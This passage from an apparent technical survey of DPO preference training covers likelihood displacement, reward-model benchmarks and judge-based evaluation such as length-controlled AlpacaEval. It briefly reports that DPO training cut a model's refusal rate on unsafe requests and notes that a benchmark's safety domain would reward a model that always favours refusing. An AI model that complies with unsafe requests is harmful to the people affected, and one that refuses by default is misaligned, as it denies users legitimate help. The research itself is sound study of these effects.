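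They also showed that displacement can make a model less safe. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs with refusals as the preferred answers. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Some of the probability lost by the preferred refusals had shifted to answers that complied. Filtering out the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss.

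Other researchers attribute more of the decline to the fine-tuning stage. *From r to Q* (2024) reports that when DPO follows fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both answers fall while the margin between them grows. For answers sampled from the reference model, the implicit reward must fall below zero on average once the model changes, because the mean log-ratio equals minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, a measure of distance that is positive whenever they differ. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers makes them resemble such samples, so their implicit rewards fall too. On the Reddit summaries, chosen answers kept a positive implicit reward when DPO started without fine-tuning. But Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

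*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked how single training steps affected related texts. A step on one pair made the chosen answer more likely and also raised the likelihood of other answers with a similar meaning, while an unrelated answer hardly changed. The paper suggests this spillover as a possible reason for displacement. A step that lowers the likelihood of one pair's rejected answer could also lower that of another pair's chosen answer if the two are alike. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared likelihoods on test data before and after DPO and found that they had dropped dramatically for both chosen and rejected answers, so the effect is not confined to training pairs.

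Whether this matters depends on the task. A request for a poem has countless good answers, so a model can lose some probability on the one in the dataset and still answer well. A mathematics problem has one correct result and a limited number of sound ways to reach it, and *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that this makes DPO unsuitable for reasoning. In its runs, the reward of the correct answers stopped growing late in training and the reward of the wrong ones fell sharply. *BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a loss that balances the optimization of chosen and rejected answers. Average accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks rose from 18.8% with DPO to 28.9% with the new loss for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 35.0% to 46.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The new loss changes several things at once, so protecting the chosen answers may not account for all of the gain.

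The simplest remedy for displacement is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. Another, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, though *Rethinking DPO* reports that it has shortcomings much like DPO's. Displacement is easier to detect than to fix, because Hugging Face's library logs "rewards/chosen", the average implicit reward of the chosen answers, alongside accuracy. When the reference model is also the starting model, as in standard DPO, a negative value means that the chosen answers have on average become less likely, regardless of the accuracy.

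## Choosing preference pairs to test on

Ranking accuracy depends on the test pairs as well as on the score. Researchers either hold back part of a preference dataset or use a benchmark built to test reward models. Held-out pairs resemble the training data, so they show whether a model has learned the preferences in that data, but noisy labels limit the accuracy any model can reach. The benchmarks mostly have cleaner labels but contain other kinds of prompts and answers, so low accuracy on them may only mean that the training data didn't cover such cases.

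### Held-out pairs and noisy labels

HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) have test splits, and AlpacaFarm has a validation split. UltraFeedback was released without a test set (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*), so later studies test on a held-out part of it.

Most preference datasets record one person's vote per pair or only the overall result. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A in every pair, and one randomly chosen person labels each pair. A model that always picks the majority's favourite will match only 70% of the labels. The other 30% count as errors, even though the model picked the answer most people prefer.

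Lambert and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the accuracy ceiling at 60–70% for older test sets such as HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summarisation data, because annotators disagree. That range is probably too low for HH-RLHF. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on that dataset with DPO and measured a reward accuracy of 75.3% on held-out pairs.

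One possible reason is that people confuse the ceiling with the rate at which two raters agree. If 70% of people prefer A, two random raters agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), yet the ceiling is 70%. More generally, if two raters agree on a share $A$ of all pairs, the ceiling lies between

$$A \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is lowest when every pair is either unanimous or a toss-up, and highest when all pairs are equally contested. At 65% agreement, the ceiling can be anywhere from 65% to 77%.

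Label noise also shrinks the measured differences between models. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong and these errors are unrelated to the model's own, a true accuracy of $a$ is measured as $e + (1-2e)a$. With 30% wrong labels, a model that is right on 90% of pairs scores 66% and one that is right on 80% scores 62%. The ten-point gap shrinks to four points, which is easy to miss in a small test set.

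Two of the four datasets partly avoid this problem. AlpacaFarm has four votes per pair, so a researcher can keep only the pairs on which at least three people agreed, although this also removes the hardest cases. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which avoids disagreement between people. Lin and colleagues' models scored 75–83% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and 71–75% on HH-RLHF, but the higher UltraFeedback scores measure agreement with GPT-4, including any biases in its ratings.

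### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench partly to get away from noisy labels. They chose pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Its four main sections contain 2,985 pairs:

| Section | Pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answers from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, usually a clearly stronger one against a weaker one |
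| Chat Hard | 456 | MT-Bench answers with closer ratings, and trick questions from LLMBar, a set that includes examples designed to fool judges |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals against harmful answers, plus 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and deserve an answer |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 447 mathematics problems with a correct and a flawed solution, and 984 programming tasks with correct and buggy code |

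A fifth section, Prior Sets, has about 17,200 pairs from four older test sets: 9,000 comparisons of summaries, 6,192 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness data, 1,741 pairs from SHP and 221 from an Anthropic set on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each of the four sets counts equally towards the section's score, so one pair in the smallest set has about 40 times the weight of a summary pair. Lambert and colleagues give the section half the weight of each other section in the final score, partly because it is noisy.

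RewardBench scores a DPO model by reward accuracy. It runs the trained model and its reference model on both answers in a pair, and counts the pair as correct if the chosen answer has the higher log-ratio of trained to reference probability. The method needs the right reference model, which developers don't always release. The SimPO and ORPO losses contain no reference model, so training with them doesn't optimise this log-ratio.

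In 2024, DPO models did much worse than dedicated reward models on the older sets. The DPO models in the paper's main tables scored about 41–56% on Prior Sets, while the leading classifiers (language models with a final layer that outputs a score) reached 71–75%. Tülu 2 DPO 70B scored 97.5% on Chat but only 52.8% on Prior Sets. The 7B and 13B versions scored 47.7% and 49.5% on Prior Sets, so size helped a little.

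Lambert and colleagues concluded that DPO models fail to generalise to these test sets, but they compared finished models with different training data. Some reward models had been trained on the training splits of the same older datasets. The Starling reward models had not, and the 34B version still scored 71.4%, so training on those splits can't explain the whole gap. All of these models are now outdated, and a fair comparison would train both kinds of reward model on the same pairs.

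### RM-Bench and the effect of style

The Chat section of RewardBench pairs answers from strong models with answers from weak ones. Stronger models tend to write longer, more neatly formatted answers, so a reward model can pick the better answer without judging its content. In an example about Schrödinger's cat from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation and 4.47 to a copy made incorrect by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the incorrect answer got 4.66.

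RM-Bench used GPT-4o to write nearly all the correct and incorrect answers, so that general differences in quality between writers would not reveal which answer was correct. The main exception is the set of harmful requests, for which an uncensored Llama model wrote the bad answers. For chat, RM-Bench prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, it sampled several answers and used known solutions or software tests to find a right and a wrong one.

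Each answer comes in three styles: short, long plain text, and long text with Markdown formatting. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. With 1,327 prompts, that makes nearly 12,000 comparisons. Liu and colleagues report three accuracies:

- **Easy:** the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
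- **Hard:** the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested, at 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, where an attractive style pushed it below chance. SOLAR 10.7B Instruct had the opposite bias, scoring 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones.

The design also prevents a preference for one style from raising the overall average above chance. A scorer that always picked the more elaborate answer and guessed when the styles matched would get 100%, 50% and 0% on the three levels, for an average of 50%. A scorer that always picked the shorter answer would also average 50%. This makes RM-Bench useful for testing raw log-likelihoods, which are biased towards short answers.

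### RewardBench 2

RewardBench's prompts largely come from existing benchmarks, some of which researchers also use to judge finished models. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They also checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong answers |
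|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, with labels on which two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct result, which the researchers checked by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Proper refusal of a request |
| Focus | 495 | Whether the answer addresses the actual question |
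| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers against incorrect ones |

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the model must give the correct one the highest score. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Prompts in the Ties domain have several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The score there depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains.

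Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which led the first version with 89.0, gets 66.5 on the second. New, harder prompts may explain some of the drop, but the format alone, in which a model must score the correct answer above three incorrect ones, could produce a similar one. If a model has a 90% chance of scoring the correct answer above each incorrect one, independently of the others, it scores it above all three only 73% of the time. In practice its errors are probably related, which would make the drop smaller. Even so, a score of 70 on RewardBench 2 represents much better discrimination than 70% on ordinary pairs.

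The Safety domain doesn't test for over-refusal, which matters for preference-trained chat models. Each prompt has one appropriate refusal and three answers that comply, so a model that always favoured refusing could score very well. The first RewardBench has 250 harmless prompts that would expose this bias.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Researchers produced many of the wrong answers in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 by asking a model to make mistakes, and these may differ from ordinary mistakes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark built from real users' votes and from errors that models made when asked to answer correctly.

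The first part has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes come from 6,120 people and the answers from 20 models. Users wrote the prompts in more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues leave out ties when they compute accuracy. Each pair has only one vote, so the ceiling described above applies too. Frick and colleagues also use the scores to rank the 20 models and compare that ranking with the users' ranking, which averages out much of the noise in individual votes.

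The second part has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each. The prompts come from five benchmarks with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (code) and IFEval (instruction following). One of four models wrote all 32 answers to each prompt. Frick and colleagues discarded prompts that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, with some exceptions for benchmarks with few valid options. They then drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. A researcher can also have a reward model pick the best of the 32 answers and check whether that answer is correct.

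The second part is difficult even for strong reward models. The best one in the paper's comparison, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69% on the pairs. A length baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, averaged 46%, and 31% on code, so a high score is less likely to come from favoring long answers.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a common starting point for preference training, is one of the four models that wrote the answers. A study that starts from it can therefore use PPE to test rankings on answers the model might plausibly have produced.

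### Implicit rewards against trained reward models

Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO would generalise to new data compared with an explicit reward function. The RewardBench results suggested that it would do worse, and Lin and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on the same preferences in two ways, once with DPO and once as a classifier. They trained separately on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena votes, with three random seeds, then tested each resulting model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets.

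On the dataset they were trained on, the two types were about equal, with the classifier more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the classifier was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst. The implicit reward was also less accurate in two narrower tests with Gemma 2B, one that changed the type of text to summarise and one that changed which model had written the answers.

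The results on RewardBench were less uniform. After training on UltraFeedback, Gemma 2B averaged 69.4% as a classifier and 63.8% with the implicit reward. After training on Arena votes, the implicit reward did better, averaging 60.1% compared with 56.3% for the classifier.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, again in both ways on the same pairs. They tested the models on new subjects and also on new wording, which they produced by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. The table gives average accuracies over the six models.

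| Training data | Test data | Trained reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same answers, new wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback variants and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

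The implicit reward is much more sensitive to wording, but it isn't generally worse on unfamiliar subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, it was about ten points better on mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues explain the sensitivity by how each reward uses the language model. A trained reward model computes its score from a vector that represents the whole prompt and answer. If only the scoring layer changes, one training step on a pair changes the score of some other answer $y$ in proportion to

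$$\langle h(y),\, h(y_w) - h(y_l)\rangle$$

where $h$ is the vector for each answer with its prompt. An answer gains if its vector lies closer to that of the chosen answer than to that of the rejected one. These vectors largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase usually gains too.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one word takes probability from other words that would fit in the same place. A training step that favours "I agree" can therefore lower the reward of another expression of agreement.

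The effect is easiest to see with one-token answers. Suppose that training changes only the output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The gap between two tokens' log-probabilities depends only on those tokens' vectors, so training on a pair changes only those two vectors. Two tokens that never appear in the training data therefore keep equal implicit rewards, and accuracy on them stays at 50% however long training lasts. A trained reward model can still rank them correctly if the underlying vectors separate good answers from bad.

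Razin and colleagues found an even more extreme result with full-length answers. They wrote four ways to agree with a statement and four ways to disagree, then trained four models to prefer agreement. Both types of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the trained reward models stayed at 100% accuracy, but the implicit rewards fell to about 2%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so training had reversed the order of most paraphrased pairs.

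Razin and colleagues found evidence against another plausible explanation, that a DPO model must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them, and producing them is often harder. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. Pythia-1B reached 99.3% accuracy on new networks with the implicit reward and 98.0% as a trained reward model. Yet the DPO-trained model generated no correct routes, even for the networks in its training data.

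The paper's theory explains how a model can have near-perfect reward accuracy but no ability to write a good answer. Training can give correct answers a reward lead of $\delta$ without raising their total probability by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For a lead of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the starting model finds a correct route once in $10^{20}$ attempts, the trained model may still need more than $10^{15}$ attempts. The experiment is an unusually clear example of this.

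The two studies conflict on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues' Gemma 2B, trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning section as a classifier and 71.7% with the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues report a similar 72.0% for the implicit reward, but their classifiers averaged only 62.1%. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the test sets overlap only partly. Most of the disagreement seems to come from how well the classifiers transfer, which may depend heavily on the model and training settings.

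Liu and colleagues provide further evidence for the implicit reward. On RM-Bench, they compared DPO models and classifiers from the 13B Tülu 2.5 series that were trained on the same data. The implicit reward scored 2 to 5 points higher with each of the four training datasets. Two of RM-Bench's four domains are mathematics and code, so this fits Razin and colleagues' result better than Lin and colleagues'.

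Liu and colleagues also scored the same DPO models on the same pairs without the reference model, which amounts to ranking by raw log-likelihood. Accuracy fell from 62.1% to 54.4% for DPO trained on HH-RLHF, and from 58.8% to 44.6% for DPO trained on Nectar, another set with GPT-4 labels. RM-Bench balances the styles, so a simple preference for short answers can't explain accuracy below 50%. But length can decide so many of the comparisons between different styles that the rankings barely reflect which answer is correct.

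### Matching the pairs to the question

Held-out pairs from the training dataset are the natural choice for testing whether a loss has taught a model the preferences in that data. The SimPO and Selective DPO papers both measured reward accuracy on held-out data. If the DPO model will be used as a reward model, for example to label answers for another round of training, performance on new wording and new subjects matters more, and the purpose-built sets are better for testing that. RM-Bench is still used for reward models. *AdaJudge* (2026) tests on it and on JudgeBench, which measures whether a judge can recognise objectively correct answers.

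A good result on one of these sets doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A paper that reports results on two or three of these sets should also state what data the methods were trained on, because changing the training data can reverse the ranking of two methods.

| Test set | What it tests | Chance level | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test split | Agreement with individual human raters | 50% | Models trained on HH-RLHF |
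| SHP, test split | Agreement with Reddit votes | 50% | Transfer to everyday human writing |
| AlpacaFarm, validation split | Agreement with several raters per pair | 50% | Studying label noise and idealised accuracy |
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | Agreement with GPT-4 | 50% | Models trained on UltraFeedback |
| RewardBench | Chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning | 50% | Comparison with results from 2024 |
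| RewardBench 2 | Picking the correct answer from four, plus ties | 25%, except Ties | Comparing strong reward models on newer prompts |
| RM-Bench | Substance against length and formatting | 50% | Checking for style bias |
| PPE, human votes | Agreement with Chatbot Arena users | 50% | Broad human preferences in many languages |
| PPE, checkable answers | Correctness among answers from one model | 50% on pairs | Ranking a model's natural successes and errors |

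## Running the benchmarks that judge generated answers

A score on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 depends on more settings than ranking accuracy does, because the trained model first has to write the answers. Papers often use different settings for the same benchmark.

### From prompt to score

Suppose a researcher wants the AlpacaEval 2 score of a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO. The benchmark has 805 fixed prompts, chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. The researcher puts each prompt into the model's chat template, the set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The template should match the one used in training, because a model given unfamiliar markers may continue the user's text instead of answering it.

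Small template errors are easy to miss. The released SimPO models for Llama 3 use Llama 3's original tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. With the updated tokenizer, the text-generation library vLLM occasionally puts two start-of-text markers before the prompt instead of one, which can change the score.

The next choice is how to turn the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. Sampling draws one at random, with a temperature that controls how often unlikely tokens come up. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several improvements to DPO, uses a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1 for every model. The top-p setting limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 10% of the probability. Often only one token qualifies, so these settings are close to greedy decoding despite the fairly high temperature.

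The researcher also sets a maximum answer length. *RainbowPO* allows 4,096 new tokens. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) set the limit at 2,048 for a study of how consistent judges are, and this cut off some of the longer answers on Arena-Hard. A method that makes a model write more would have more of its answers cut off.

The baseline model for AlpacaEval 2 is gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023. It answered the prompts once, and the benchmark stores its answers, so every new model is compared against the same ones.

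The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the prompt, both answers and an instruction to pick the better one. Judges can favor an answer because of its position, so AlpacaEval randomizes the order. Its judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, rather than only a verdict, and a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a win. The win rate is the average over all 805 prompts, times 100. AlpacaEval saves the judge's verdicts by default, so a second run on unchanged answers may not give an independent result.

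Many other evaluations have the judge write an explanation that ends in a verdict, which a program then extracts. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of the verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro were unreadable, mostly because the explanation hit the token limit before the verdict appeared. Ayyagari attributes this to a repetition bug triggered by a very small reasoning budget. Having the judge return its verdict in a fixed field solved the problem, and at least 99.8% of verdicts in the main study were valid. Papers rarely report how many verdicts were lost or whether those were counted as ties.

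### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's raw win rate depends heavily on how much a model writes. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed this by telling models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50.0% against its own answers by definition, but it scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail.

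This matters for offline preference methods because they often make answers longer. Dubois and colleagues therefore estimate what the win rate would have been if the tested model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. They model the judge's preference on each prompt with a logistic regression. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that the tested model $m$ wins on prompt $x$ is

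$$q_m(x) = \sigma\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m(x) - \ell_b(x)}{s_m}\right) + \psi_m d_x\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The formula has three terms:

- $\theta_m$ is the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline.
- The middle term is the effect of length. It takes the difference between the two answers' lengths, $\ell_m(x) - \ell_b(x)$, and divides it by $s_m$, the standard deviation of that difference over all prompts. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. The number $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the model's results.
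- $d_x$ reflects how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and $\psi_m$ how strongly this affects the tested model's chances.

The fitting has two stages. A regression over all models on the leaderboard first estimates $d_x$ for every prompt. The other three numbers then come from a separate regression for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions:

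$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma(\theta_m + \psi_m d_x)$$

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the regression gives $\theta_m = -0.6$, $\phi_m = 0.8$ and $\psi_m = 1$, and the standard deviation of the length difference is 800 characters. Here are three of the prompts:

| Prompt | $d_x$ | Extra length | Predicted win rate | With the length term at zero |
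|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | 1,200 characters | 65.1% | 47.5% |
| B | 0 | 400 characters | 44.3% | 35.4% |
| C | −0.5 | 800 characters | 38.0% | 25.0% |
| Average | | | 49.1% | 36.0% |

On prompt A, the length difference is 1.5 standard deviations. Since $\tanh(1.5)$ is about 0.91, the length term is 0.72 and the sum is $-0.6 + 0.72 + 0.5 = 0.62$, or 65.1%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.1, or 47.5%. The model looked about as good as the baseline, but 13 points of its win rate came from length.

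The length-corrected score is predicted from the pattern in the judge's existing verdicts, without having it judge shortened answers. A model whose answers are shorter than the baseline's usually gains from the correction. On the March 2024 leaderboard, two Mistral models, one trained with DPO and one with KTO, had raw win rates of 34.9% and 33.2%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. Their answers were 28% and 23% longer than the baseline's, while those of Claude 3 Opus were about a third shorter. After the correction, the two Mistral models had 30.0% and 29.7%, and Claude 3 Opus had 40.4%.

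Correcting for length can also shrink the gap between two preference methods. In the SimPO experiments with Mistral 7B Instruct, SimPO led DPO by 9.9 points on the raw win rate (34.8% to 24.9%) but by only 5.3 points on the length-controlled win rate (32.1% to 26.8%).

Dubois and colleagues repeated their test with concise and detailed answers after the correction. GPT-4 Turbo now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 2.1 still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%, so the correction is far from complete. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, though, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

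They also tried to game the correction by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving alone only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the model then lost whenever its answers were short, the regression attributed the losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A small penalty on $\phi_m$, which makes the regression attribute results to the model's general strength where possible, lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

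That penalty probably weakens the correction in the opposite case, where a model's answers are all longer than the baseline's by about the same amount. The length term would then be nearly constant, so the regression could not separate it from $\theta_m$, and most of the benefit of length would stay in the score. The correction works best when a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's.

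The main evidence for the length-controlled win rate is that it ranks models much as Chatbot Arena's users do, with a rank correlation of 0.98 over 38 models, compared with 0.94 for the raw win rate. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so it may be due to chance. The 38 models range from weak open models to the best commercial ones of the time, and most sensible measures would put those in roughly the right order. A study of preference methods compares versions of a single model that may be only two or three points apart, and a high correlation over the whole range is weak evidence that the judge ranks such close versions correctly.

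### Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the TL;DR comparison

| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline answers | Original judge | Score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | gpt-4-1106-preview | gpt-4-1106-preview | Win rate, raw and length-controlled | Chatbot Arena rankings |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | gpt-4-0314 | gpt-4-1106-preview | Win rate | Chatbot Arena rankings |
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | None | GPT-4 | Average grade from 1 to 10 | Human preferences between answers |
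| Reddit TL;DR | Forum posts | Human-written summaries | GPT-4 | Win rate | Human raters |

Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena and were selected for difficulty, so it has many more programming and technical questions than AlpacaEval. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and chooses from five verdicts that distinguish a clear win from a narrow one. In the original scoring code, a clear win counts as three narrow ones, so a model can raise its score without winning on more prompts.

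The standard Arena-Hard v0.1 score has no length correction, which is one reason it can disagree with AlpacaEval 2. In the SimPO experiments with Llama 3 8B Base, IPO beat DPO on Arena-Hard by 17.8% to 15.9% but lost on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 14.4% to 18.2%. The two benchmarks also use different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Version 2 of Arena-Hard, from 2025, has 500 new prompts on subjects such as software engineering and mathematics, and another 250 for creative writing. GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 judges the answers. The baseline answers come from o3-mini for the technical prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the creative ones. A score of 50% on the technical part means parity with a 2025 reasoning model, whereas on version 0.1 it meant parity with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The same model can score well on the old version and very low on the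 new one, so readers need to know which version a paper used.

MT-Bench has 80 prompts in eight categories. Each prompt has a follow-up request, such as rewriting the first answer in another style. GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10 without comparing them to a baseline, and the score is the average of the 160 grades. In the original study, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time.

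MT-Bench no longer separates good models well. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 11 preference methods, including the one it proposes, with four starting models. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, all 11 methods scored between 8.0 and 8.3 on MT-Bench, and the starting model scored 8.1. On AlpacaEval 2, the same methods had length-controlled win rates between 26.9% and 49.1%. SimPO had one of the lower MT-Bench scores, 8.0, despite a win rate of 44.7%, while IPO scored 8.3 with a win rate of 35.6%. Liao and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's poor separation to its small number of prompts and to the judge grading one answer at a time.

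MT-Bench is still of some use with weaker models, because it can reveal a failed run even where it can't rank the successful ones. Mistral 7B Base scored 6.3 after fine-tuning and between 6.8 and 7.5 after preference training. Liao and colleagues also found that several values of $\beta$ in DPO made the same model score below its starting point, although the training curves looked much alike.

Stronger models score close to the maximum. In Ayyagari's study, ten models from the Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen families averaged 9.58 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The average is high partly because this judge's grading is lenient, since changing the judge moved the grades by about two points. Ayyagari also had each turn graded separately, without showing the judge the first turn when it graded the second, so these figures are not directly comparable with ordinary MT-Bench scores.

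The TL;DR comparison is older and narrower. The people who wrote the posts also wrote the human summaries, often hastily, so DPO's 61% win rate against them is less impressive than it may sound. Rafailov and colleagues tested a range of temperatures, and the DPO and PPO figures are both for temperature 0.

The wording of the judge prompt also mattered. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did, so the early DPO experiments used a prompt that also asked for concision. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. The comparison is still useful for repeating those experiments, but summarizing forum posts is a small part of what chat models do.

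### Tests that need no judge

Preference training can improve a model's style while damaging its other abilities in ways that a judge doesn't detect or the benchmark's prompts don't test. Many papers therefore add tests with answers that a program can check. IFEval has about 540 prompts with precise constraints, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas, and a script checks whether the answer follows them. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and a script compares the final number with the correct one.

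*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) is a good example of what these tests can catch. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues compared ways of choosing answer pairs for preference training, with 30 models answering each prompt. They then used DPO to train Tülu 3 8B on each resulting dataset, starting from a version that had only had supervised fine-tuning. In the simplest method, MaxMin, a judge model picks the best and worst of the 30 answers. The table compares MaxMin with DeltaQwen, which always pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model.

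| Test | Before DPO | After DPO on MaxMin pairs | After DPO on DeltaQwen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 8.3% | 37.2% | 39.9% |
| GSM8K | 75.8% | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8% | 61.8% | 59.8% |
| IFEval | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.0% |

MaxMin more than quadrupled the AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, by 1.6 points. That is twice the 0.8 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as a meaningful difference. DeltaQwen had an even larger gain on AlpacaEval 2 and also improved IFEval, so a higher score from the judge doesn't have to come with worse instruction following. Both used the same training loss, so the choice of pairs made the difference.

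An average of such tests mostly reflects the test with the largest changes. Across all the selection methods in the study, gains on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 2 to 32 points, while changes on IFEval ranged from −1.6 to +5. Melikidze and colleagues note that DeltaQwen's lead over one of their own methods comes disproportionately from AlpacaEval 2.

Liao and colleagues' results suggest that the loss function can matter too. For Mistral 7B Instruct, SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO but a lower IFEval score (46.9 to 51.8). SimPO also scored lower on IFEval for Llama 3 8B Instruct (65.0 to 67.6). The comparison leaves out the starting models, so it doesn't establish whether SimPO reduced instruction-following ability or just improved it less than DPO did. A reduction is plausible, since SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, a summary of the SimPO code repository, warns that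 later versions of the Llama 3 models perform better but may struggle with structured output, possibly because they have forgotten how to produce it.

The other usual tests come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which Liao and colleagues also used. Besides IFEval, it includes MATH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and two reasoning tests, BBH and MuSR. MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro also supply prompts for PPE. On many of the leaderboard's tests, small models score so low that differences between methods mean little. For example, every method in Liao and colleagues' comparison scored between 2.9 and 3.5 on MATH with Mistral 7B Instruct.

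### Safety tests

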